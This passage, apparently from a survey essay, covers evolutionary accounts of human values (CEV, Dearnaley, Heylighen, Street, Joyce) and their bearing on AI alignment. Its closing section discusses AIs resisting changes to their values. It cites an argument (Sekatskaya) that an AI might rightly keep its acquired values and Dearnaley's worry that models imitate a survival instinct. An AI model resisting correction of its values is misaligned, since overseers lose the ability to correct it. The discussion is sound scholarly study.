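The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. It also needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

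Yudkowsky expected his paper to be out of date within weeks and later said this had happened in two days, though he thought the text was still roughly right. Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether such an extrapolation would reach any answer, or whether it could reach several. He would rather define human values using a science that explains what people value, why, and when they go wrong.

### A ranking with gaps

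LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short summary of the idea, describes an AI that looks for the desires on which people converge. Dearnaley quotes a version in which the AI then generates its utility function from those desires. A utility function ranks every outcome against every other, but Dearnaley thinks evolved values amount to an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. The rankings it does contain have to be consistent, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

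Four imaginary futures illustrate this. In Freedom, people choose their own jobs and partners, and families scatter. In Closeness, people live among their relatives, who have a say in their jobs and partners. Closeness without parks is the same as Closeness, except that the towns have no parks or flowers. In Extinction, everyone is dead. Suppose people's shared adaptations favour living over dying and flowers over no flowers, but don't settle how much freedom is worth giving up for close ties.

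| Pair | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Freedom and Extinction | Freedom is better |
| Closeness and Extinction | Closeness is better |
| Closeness without parks and Extinction | Closeness without parks is better |
| Closeness and Closeness without parks | Closeness is better |
| Freedom and Closeness | Unranked |
| Freedom and Closeness without parks | Unranked |

"Unranked" doesn't mean "equally good". If Freedom were exactly as good as Closeness both with and without parks, the parks would make no difference, but they do, because people like them.

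A utility function *u* fits the ordering if *u*(A) > *u*(B) whenever A ranks above B. Here are three that fit, with invented numbers:

| Future | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Closeness | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Closeness without parks | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first function puts Freedom at the top, the second puts it below both versions of Closeness, and the third puts it between them. A function that counts paperclips doesn't fit the ordering, at least if human extinction would leave more steel for making paperclips. An AI that runs on a utility function has to use one of the functions that fit, and the ordering gives no reason to choose one over another.

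The size of the numbers matters too. Suppose the AI must choose between Closeness for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of Freedom and a 1% chance of Extinction. Under the first function, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which is more than 7, so the AI takes it. If Extinction were worth −1,000 instead of 0, which fits the same ordering, the gamble would be worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and the AI would refuse it.

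Dearnaley clearly wants the cautious AI. He calls human extinction almost as bad as anything could be, and recommends that AIs treat survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one. But to be cautious, an AI has to know how much worse extinction is than the alternatives, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't include that information. Our ancestors never had to weigh a 1% chance that the species would die out, so it is unclear which adaptation would tell us how much worse extinction is.

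### A definition without its contents

Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychologists can't yet say what all human values are. The field "isn't anything like that mature", he writes, and much of it consists of plausible stories. He claims only to have defined the target and found a place to start. To work out the full set of values, AIs would have to more or less solve evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and the rest of psychology. They might study the genetics of values or, with a large and accurate enough simulation, run experiments on how values evolved. He thinks this is still easier than settling moral philosophy.

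A definition can be useful before anyone knows what fits it, as long as they have a way to recognise what does. In the 1840s, astronomers could search for the planet disturbing Uranus's orbit before anyone had identified Neptune, because they knew how to recognise a planet. An AI would need a way to recognise adaptations, and Smith's matching problem is worst for traits found only in humans, which probably include much of morality. A simulation of human evolution would also have to assume a good deal about ancestral conditions, and the AI would be unsure of those conditions.

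Requiring values to be adaptations is a problem even if researchers can reliably identify adaptations, because the requirement excludes by-products. Dearnaley lists opposition to incest among the clear verdicts of human moral intuition, but Lieberman and colleagues regard the condemnation of other people's incest as a by-product of the aversion to committing it. If they are right, the condemnation isn't a human value under Dearnaley's definition. A love of music wouldn't count either if music turned out to be a by-product of language. It would be odd for an AI to stop caring whether people had music because of convincing evidence about its origins.

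Elsewhere in the essay, Dearnaley refers more loosely to the shared evolved machinery behind people's moral intuitions. Using that wording would easily fix the definition, because it includes evolutionary by-products. But a value would then count because people share it, regardless of why it evolved, so an AI could learn most of what it needed from living people.

### Where people disagree

A commenter on the essay objected that human values constantly conflict, and that a value should at least help someone make a decision. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority of people share. He thinks evolved values are compatible with many kinds of society and that different circumstances call for different norms, so he doesn't regard the definition's gaps as a defect.

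He also suggested that some disagreements could come from a single shared adaptation. If people who grow up in dangerous times consistently care more about social cohesion, the definition could include a rule like "if your society was in danger when you were young, give cohesion more weight". This rule would help an AI predict who prefers Closeness, but it wouldn't help the AI plan a town for both people who grew up in war and people who grew up in peace, since it gives the two groups opposite preferences.

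Dearnaley leaves open what should happen if 2–4% of people have genes for different values. The commenter thought, based on politics, that the split was closer to 50–50, at least for values that people can't pursue separately. These figures aren't really comparable, because voters can disagree for non-genetic reasons. But twin studies suggest that genetic differences contribute to differences in political and religious values, so the problem probably extends beyond a tiny minority.

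CEV handles disagreement better, at least in theory, because Yudkowsky specifies that the AI should leave options open when people's wishes diverge. An AI that followed Dearnaley's definition could adopt the same policy. It would rule out Extinction, keep the parks, and let people choose between Freedom and Closeness. It would then need a way to count their choices. Dearnaley proposes that everyone in the society should count roughly equally, because the sense of fairness is an adaptation that other social primates share.

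### Dominance and tribal loyalty

The same commenter pointed out that human adaptations include not just fairness but also ambition and a desire for dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI, and loyalty to one's own tribe. Relatedly, Dale and Saad think humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

An AI can serve people's values without having them, which answers part of this worry. Dearnaley gives the example of an AI that plans cities and needs to know that people like flowers. The commenter agreed that the AI wouldn't have to like flowers itself. Similarly, an AI could understand the desire for power without wanting power.

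A remaining problem is that the AI would also serve people who want power over others. The evolved compromises in the second part of Dearnaley's definition might restrain them, but those compromises evolved among members of the same group. In Alger and Weibull's model, for instance, when people can recognise each other's groups, selection favours some morality within groups and none between them.

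Dearnaley replied that the tribe is now the whole human species and its pets. Eight billion people share a global culture, some of them have nuclear weapons, and extinction is permanent. He added that the human tendency to think of tribes as small has been maladaptive for millennia. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists were destroying each other at that moment.

Treating humanity as one group is an attractive policy, but Dearnaley reaches it by thinking about present dangers and overruling the evolved disposition. He himself says that disposition is for small tribes, so the policy doesn't come from it.

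### Adaptations or fitness?

His reason for overruling it is that it has become maladaptive. This doesn't fit his definition, which identifies values with adaptations, whether or not they still help people leave descendants.

Dearnaley makes the same switch in some of his other practical advice. He says, for example, that giving moral weight to AIs would be maladaptive and could lead to human extinction, although he accepts that people are naturally inclined to do it. One commenter replied that their own values were sacred to them, whatever evolution might favour.

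In his defence, Dearnaley says he is only giving practical advice to readers who don't want everyone to die. He says that evolutionary psychology "ducks" the question of what people ought to value, though his earlier series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* described evolution as solving it. The defence works, but it makes fitness irrelevant, because people's wish not to die out is enough to justify the advice if it reduces the risk.

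The switch is even clearer in the discussion of his follow-up essay, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026). There he rules out a future in which people become sterile and something else replaces them, because they would all have zero fitness. He likes this argument because fitness has a precise meaning. But their fitness would also be zero if everyone had freely decided not to have children, and most people would see a great difference between that and forced sterilisation. He also points out that sterilising people against their will is a crime against humanity, which is a much better reason to rule out that future.

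### Back to extrapolated volition

Dearnaley expects the AIs to ask what to do when an adaptation misfires under modern conditions, as the taste for sugar does. They could respect the taste people have, act on the taste people would have if they had evolved in today's world, look for a compromise, or invent a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this question. If there is no easy fix, he would have the AIs discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and met Yudkowsky's other conditions, to which he adds "and also were more evolved".

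The addition could have strange results. If people had evolved for thousands of generations with reliable contraception, they would probably have a much stronger desire for children, because those without it would have left few descendants. An AI guided by what such people would want might decide that a contented childless couple was making a mistake. Dearnaley suggests limiting the extrapolation but doesn't specify how far it should go.

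Another commenter thought the proposal was a continuation of CEV and not an alternative to it. Dearnaley largely agreed, and admitted that his subtitle, which calls it "an Alternative Proposal to CEV", was an oversimplification. He still considers evolutionary psychology a firmer place to start. He also argues that the ability to reflect on one's values and change them is itself an adaptation, which people need mainly when their other adaptations fail.

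Someone might ask an AI for advice about a pension, fertility treatment or moving to another continent. Our ancestors faced none of these decisions in anything like their present form. For many of the questions people would ask, the definition would provide little more than a starting point, and the AI would have to extrapolate almost from the beginning.

### Starting from what humanity needs

An earlier proposal starts from the conditions for human existence rather than from evolved psychology. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, list five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if humanity chose the opposite of any of these, it would go extinct, and nobody would be left to value anything. The values apply to groups, so a hermit or a childless person doesn't violate them.

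We can use this list without finding out which of our traits are adaptations, but it gives an AI very little guidance. It ranks Extinction last among the four imaginary futures and leaves the other three unranked, because people can survive without parks. Survival also requires only a modest amount of truth and education. Hou and Green observe that our ancestors knew enough to stay alive even if they didn't know very much. A cruel society that taught its children to farm might satisfy all five values for centuries.

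Hou and Green hope that a more generous reading of the five values could also support human flourishing. They accept that developers would have to turn the values into more specific principles before training a model on them. Most of the hard choices would come at that stage, such as whether an AI that promotes "society" should encourage a young woman to stay near her parents or take a job abroad.

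### Many mechanisms and no total

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also starts with survival, but focuses on how organisms manage it. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Even its membrane lets in food and keeps out toxins. Heylighen thinks value began with this difference between what helps an organism maintain itself and what threatens it.

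Natural selection then added what Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called "vicarious selectors", mechanisms inside the organism that stand in for selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Selectors that evolved later tend to help organisms anticipate harm earlier. Pain makes a person pull back from thorns, but someone who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk round it. In humans, these selectors also include emotions, beliefs and social norms.

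Self-maintenance can't fully explain human values, because a mother who runs into a burning house to save her child risks her own life. Inclusive fitness explains her behaviour much better. Heylighen counts reproduction as part of the same basic process as self-maintenance, which accounts for her behaviour but stretches the idea of maintaining oneself.

Heylighen also claims that organisms never combine the outputs of all these mechanisms into one utility. Each mechanism responds to particular things, and circumstances determine which one prevails. A hungry person on a diet eats without restraint and remembers the diet when they are less hungry. The crack of a twig can replace curiosity with fear. Heylighen regards these conflicts as useful because each concern keeps the others from going to extremes.

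Dearnaley would let an AI use any utility function that fits the partial ordering, but Heylighen thinks that any single function will leave out things people care about. He compares such a function to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would want to eat. The first of the three functions above fits the ordering but could have this fault, because an AI that maximised it might break up every close family that stood in the way of a little more freedom.

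The claim about how organisms work doesn't by itself rule out a utility function, because such a function only has to represent a person's preferences. If someone always prefers cake when hungry and salad when full, a function can represent this by including hunger in the description of each outcome. A function fails only when the preferences are truly inconsistent, for example if they change with the order of the questions.

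Heylighen also argues that no computer could work with a realistic utility function, because there are too many possibilities to evaluate. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words. An AI could not check every answer, but it could still score a few good candidates and pick the best. He estimates that a game of chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, yet chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

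### Absorbing values from human writing

Since people are unaware of most of their values, Heylighen concludes that programmers can't write them down and that AI has to absorb them from human text. Language models do this as they learn which words usually follow which. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because that is what people write.

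This is a plausible explanation of how models learn widely shared values, but the example is a very easy one. A harder case is whether a son should put his father before what is right, because a model has probably read both Confucius's view and Xunzi's opposing one. What people publish may also differ from what they care about in private. Kirgis found that models were more lenient about disloyalty than Americans were, although the models' later training could explain that. Heylighen accepts that developers still have to add training on moral principles and safeguards against misuse.

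Heylighen's claims about AI risk are far more disputed. He argues that AI has no evolved drive to maintain itself, so it can't suffer and has no reason to dominate or exterminate people. This could be false even if his account of human values is entirely correct. If language models absorb values from human writing, they could also absorb the desire for survival and power, since human writing is full of both. Dearnaley thinks a model trained only to predict human text will imitate the human survival instinct, and that developers then have to make sure it doesn't remain one of the AI's basic goals.

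The two are closer on learning from text. *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that language models already understand human morality very well, including many cultural versions of it, so developers need only a fairly short verbal description that picks out the right parts. Evolutionary psychology might help them write it, but an instruction to respect what nearly everyone values would probably pick out many of the same things. People could also check the result against their own values without knowing anything about their ancestors.

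## Does an evolutionary origin justify a value or undermine it?

Dearnaley sets aside the question of what people ought to value, but a developer deciding what an AI should serve can't avoid it. A value's evolutionary origin doesn't settle that question by itself. If jealousy is an adaptation, it doesn't follow that an AI should respect it because it is natural, or ignore it because it is only a device for spreading genes.

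The first conclusion needs a moral premise, because premises that only describe how things are can't establish how they ought to be, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. One possible premise is that people ought to respect whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. This is a bad moral claim, since raiding neighbouring groups may have helped our ancestors reproduce too.

Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, uses fairness to illustrate the problem. Chimpanzees, monkeys and dogs all react badly to unfair treatment, so selection probably helped produce the human dislike of it. This doesn't show that fairness is good. Researchers chose to study fairness because they already valued it, so using their results to prove its value would be circular.

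### Functions as standards

Biology contains standards of a kind. Selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so a heart that pumps too weakly is malfunctioning, even if every other heart on the ward is just as weak. Perhaps evolutionary history can set a standard for conduct in the same way.

But failing a biological standard doesn't in itself give anyone a reason to act. When a patient's immune system attacks a transplanted kidney, it is doing what selection favoured, and doctors suppress it with drugs. A vasectomy stops part of the body from performing its function, but that gives a man no reason to have it reversed. People treat heart failure because they want to live. Similarly, if jealousy is an adaptation, a man who never feels it may have a malfunctioning mind, but his wife may prefer that he doesn't feel it.

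### The case for an evolutionary ethics

Felis thinks that ethics can nevertheless rest on evolution. He argues that Aristotle, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill all crossed Hume's gap by identifying something that is in fact valuable to every human being and deriving moral principles from it. Felis proposes that what is valuable to an organism is whatever benefits its fitness. Selection for helping relatives and returning favours extends this to some other individuals, and in humans, he argues, cultural selection extends it in a certain respect to everyone.

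The most persuasive part of this case is that an ethical theory has to suit the creatures who will live by it. Isolation harms people but not tigers, which live alone, and evolution helps explain the difference. A theory that ignored such facts would lead to bad advice. However, someone who knows that isolation harms prisoners can't conclude that isolating them is wrong without the moral premise that harming them is wrong.

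Fitness is also a poor measure of what is good for someone. A fertility doctor who secretly fathers fifty of his patients' children has very high fitness, but that doesn't mean his life is going well.

The philosopher Philippa Foot avoided this problem by considering how a species lives now instead of what spread its genes. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf. She argued that a person who breaks promises is likewise defective as a human being, because people need to rely on each other. A prosperous cheat may ask why he should care about being defective. Foot answered that ignoring such considerations is also unreasonable. She may be right, but biology can't establish that claim about reason.

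### Street's dilemma

According to an evolutionary debunking argument, a value is unjustified because selection produced it without regard to whether it is correct. PhilPapers' *Evolution of Morality* notes that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is an objection to deriving moral rules from evolution, but not to arguments about the status of moral beliefs.

The best-known of these arguments is by Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, or would think after reflection. In outline:

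1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of our values to be correct.
4. If it led people towards them, it must have done so because ancestors who grasped these truths left more descendants.
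5. That is a worse scientific explanation than one that doesn't mention truths about value at all.
6. So realists have to accept either that most of our values are probably mistaken or a bad scientific explanation, and we should reject realism.

In support of the first premise, Street notes that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children before strangers, and to return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a person's kindness is a reason to punish them. In her view, selection shaped simple inclinations, such as feeling that a threat to one's child calls for a response, and these influenced the judgements people went on to make. She doesn't claim that genes contain moral principles. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for. This indirect influence is compatible with Turner's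 view that genes supply rewards and people learn their values from them.

Street compares the coincidence in the third premise to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but there is no reason to expect it to.

The fifth premise compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. The realist says that they really should, and that ancestors who recognised this truth did better. Street says that ancestors who thought so looked after their children, and therefore left more descendants. Her explanation is simpler, and it also accounts for the tendency to favour one's own group, which many people now consider wrong. The realist can hardly explain that tendency by saying that people recognised a truth. Beliefs about cliffs differ from both these attitudes because people who failed to notice cliffs fell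 off them, so we have to mention real cliffs to explain why believing in them was useful.

### Joyce's argument

The philosopher Richard Joyce used similar premises in a 2006 book to reach a different conclusion:

1. People make moral judgements because the tendency to make them helped our ancestors cooperate.
2. This explanation would work equally well if nothing had ever been right or wrong.
3. Someone who learns that a belief came from a process unconnected with its truth is no longer justified in holding it, unless they have other evidence for it.
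4. We have no other evidence for our moral judgements.
5. So our moral judgements are unjustified.

Dale and Saad adapt one of Joyce's examples to explain the third premise. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was once given a pill designed to make her believe it. She should stop trusting the belief, although it could still be true. (One species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.)

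Debunking removes support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose a woman is undecided about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, then notices a strong feeling that they do. She thinks this feeling is nine times as likely if they deserve it as if they don't, so her confidence should rise from 50% to 90%. If she then learns that natural selection would have given her the feeling either way, her confidence should fall back to 50%, not to zero. According to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), Joyce needs more than a debunking argument to conclude that moral judgements are probably false.

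Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains why Street and Joyce reach different conclusions. Street rejects realism rather than accept that all our values are unjustified, which she finds too implausible. Joyce accepts that moral judgements are unjustified because he thinks they claim to describe independent truths, but he also thinks people may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

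Doubts about particular evolutionary explanations do little to protect values from debunking arguments. Kahane points out that if a moral feeling is a by-product or the result of chance, its origin has no more to do with moral truth than if it were an adaptation. So Smith's matching problem, which is serious for anyone predicting values from their functions, matters much less here. The debunker still has to show that people have evolved dispositions strong enough to explain their moral beliefs, which Kahane calls an extremely ambitious empirical claim. Culture could explain much of the agreement between societies, but Street argues that any cause with extensive enough influence on our values would raise the same problem, as long as the best explanation of those values didn't involve independent truths about value.

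### Do the arguments prove too much?

Joyce's third premise is about what people are justified in believing, and selection presumably shaped our standards for that as well. If an evolutionary origin undermines every standard, it undermines this premise too, and the argument defeats itself. Joyce would have to explain why an evolutionary origin undermines moral standards but not standards of reasoning. Street can answer more easily, because she thinks her dilemma probably extends to reasons for belief and can say that these also depend on our attitudes.

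Another reply is that reasoning can correct mistaken values that evolution gave us. People do astrophysics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and perhaps they can discover moral truths in a similar way. Street replies that astrophysics grew out of an ability to learn about physical surroundings, which was useful because it was accurate. She argues that moral reflection has no such starting point. It tests some values against others, so if nearly all of them are mistaken, the values used to find the mistakes are probably mistaken too.

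Street is right that consistency isn't enough. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Philosophers there could make this view consistent with their other values. But her reply assumes that nearly all our starting values are mistaken. Kahane thinks that values vary too much, between and within cultures, for evolution to explain them all in a straightforward way. If some values have better origins, people could use those to correct the rest. They should then trust a value less the more selection influenced it, without giving up on all their values.

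### Could selection have led people to the truth indirectly?

Realists can also deny that our values could be correct only by coincidence. The philosopher David Enoch asks us to suppose that survival is usually good. Selection favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive, so people would have ended up with many correct values even if none of their ancestors could detect moral truths.

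*Darwin and moral realism* makes a related argument by considering whether a single claim about value, such as that pain is bad, is true or false. If it is true, selection pushed people towards a truth when it made them dislike pain. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and realism can't be faulted for implying that they are. Either way, the paper argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, goes further and defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail.

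Enoch assumes in his reply that survival is good, but natural selection would have made us believe this whether or not it was true. Realists can answer that people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight. But the best explanation of what people see includes the things they see, while Street explains why people value survival without assuming that survival is good. So Enoch shows that realism is compatible with evolution, but he can't reassure someone who already doubts that survival is good.

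Some realists identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what helps people to live together. Selection could plausibly have favoured noticing such facts. Street replies that people have to rely on their moral judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, and that selection shaped those judgements too, so the dilemma also applies to how people identify the moral facts.

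Pain is a difficult case for Street because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She points out that after certain drugs or operations, some patients report having the same sensation but no longer minding it. If the sensation is no longer bad for them, its badness depended on their dislike of it. Street counts this dislike as an evaluative attitude, so she thinks the case supports her view. But a realist can accept that pain has to be disliked and still say that it would be bad even if a whole society judged it to be good. This part of the dispute is largely about what should count as realism.

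### Can we debunk some values and spare others?

Many philosophers use evolution to argue against particular values rather than all of them. Peter Singer, for example, uses it to argue against partiality. Hamilton's rule can explain why a mother would believe that she ought to save her own child before two strangers. Singer argues that equal concern for everyone has no such explanation, because it isn't adaptive. He thinks it rests on a rational intuition, and that we should therefore trust it more than partiality.

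Kahane replies that impartial concern is an extension of partial concern. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. There is nothing special about his garden, but that isn't a reason to count all the grass in the world. Similarly, if evolution undermines the mother's belief that her child matters, the fact that other children are no different doesn't show that they all matter.

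Selection explains why people care about themselves at least as well as it explains why they care about others. An egoist could use the second explanation to argue that people should care only about themselves, but the first would undermine self-interest in the same way. The philosopher Roger Crisp thinks that the rationality of self-interest has the best support from intuition, while Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter use evolution to debunk that intuition. Anyone who wants to reject some values because of their evolutionary origin and keep others needs a reason that the same argument doesn't undermine.

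The sibling studies suggest a more modest form of debunking that avoids this problem. People apparently do less for paternal half-siblings because they didn't see their own mother care for those siblings as newborns. A man who learns this may decide it is a poor reason to do less for his father's other son. He doesn't need to know whether selection tracks moral truth. He learns from the research what may have caused his feeling, and he judges that cause irrelevant based on his own view of what brothers owe each other. Another man may think a shared childhood creates special duties, and the same research gives him no reason to change his mind.

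### Choosing among evolved attitudes

On Street's own view, nothing was valuable until living things began to value it, which they did because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive. She sketches a version called constructivism, on which a person's value is correct if it would withstand scrutiny in light of all that person's other values. This avoids the dilemma because the standard for correctness comes from our evolved values, so it is no coincidence that many of them are correct.

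On this view, people can still be mistaken. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that belief after enough reflection. But he can't decide which attitudes to keep by asking which ones evolved, because selection probably influenced most of them. If a man is ashamed of his jealousy, the shame may also have evolved, perhaps because it kept our ancestors in good standing with their neighbours. He has to decide whether the jealousy or the shame fits better with everything else he cares about. Another man might reflect just as carefully and endorse his jealousy. Constructivism would then imply that his jealousy gives him a genuine reason to read his wife's messages, which many people will find hard to accept. An AI that served both him and his wife would still need a way to settle the conflict between them.

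Dale and Saad add that evidence about evolution can still matter to a constructivist. Suppose a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after reflecting on how people evolved to hold it. A constructivist would then have to count the belief as false. Constructivism is also a theory about morality that is meant to be true whatever people think of it, so someone could try to debunk the theory itself.

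### What debunking means for alignment

In Dale and Saad's view, debunking arguments matter for AI whichever kind of target developers choose:

| Target | Example | How debunking could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | What people would prefer if they were fully informed | People may want the AI to consider where their values came from |
| Procedural | The result of a vote | It may change whose votes should count, or which procedure is fair |
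| Moral | Whatever benefits all sentient beings | It may rule out some principles and make others worth taking seriously |

For example, people might want to exclude digital minds' preferences from a vote. If this bias came from the kinds of partners our ancestors could cooperate with, and had nothing to do with the moral status of digital minds, the exclusion might lose its justification. Dale and Saad also consider the more extreme possibility that all our values are hopelessly mistaken. Developers couldn't solve this by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, because deciding to do so would itself rest on a value judgement.

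Even a bad debunking argument could be dangerous if an AI accepted it. Developers could try to remove such arguments from the training data, but an AI that had never seen them in training might find them on the internet later and change its values. A capable AI might also reconstruct them, or notice that they were missing and conclude that people were hiding a good reason for it to change.

Training an AI to accept only the good arguments also has risks. An AI might learn to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribalism, then reject loyalty to friends and family on the same grounds. It might look for arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. It might also question its values because it would know they came from humans, who often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth.

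Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little. If it ignores a good argument, people may be able to correct it later, whereas accepting a bad one could make an otherwise safe system dangerous. This is reasonable as long as people can correct the AI, but Dale and Saad recognise that many values would lead an AI to resist having them changed.

Learning where a value came from doesn't always make someone want to give it up. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and even if they were certain that evolution had produced their concern for babies. She argues that an AI could also choose to keep its acquired moral values if it identified with them and people hadn't forced them on it. The example makes it plausible that an AI could keep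 its values after learning their origin. But people judge the pill by the values they already have, and an AI with bad values could refuse to give them up for the same reason.

Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. Several moral views would inform a decision without being weighted and added up. As an illustration, they suggest training three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results), and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that people evolved, for reasons unrelated to moral truth, to think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly bigger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single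 vote against would prevent the killing.

The safety of this arrangement depends on the members making different mistakes. If each member independently accepted one bad argument in ten, all three would accept only one in a thousand. But copies of one model may share weaknesses. If one bad argument in fifty exploited a weakness they all had, the parliament would accept at least twenty in a thousand. Dale and Saad suggest using different designs and training data as well, which should help.

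Requiring agreement also prevents some good actions. If each of three members independently approved 90% of good actions, all three would approve only about 73% of them. Dale and Saad think this loss is usually acceptable, because people can often correct a failure to act. They accept that the approach is much less appealing in situations such as motorway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.
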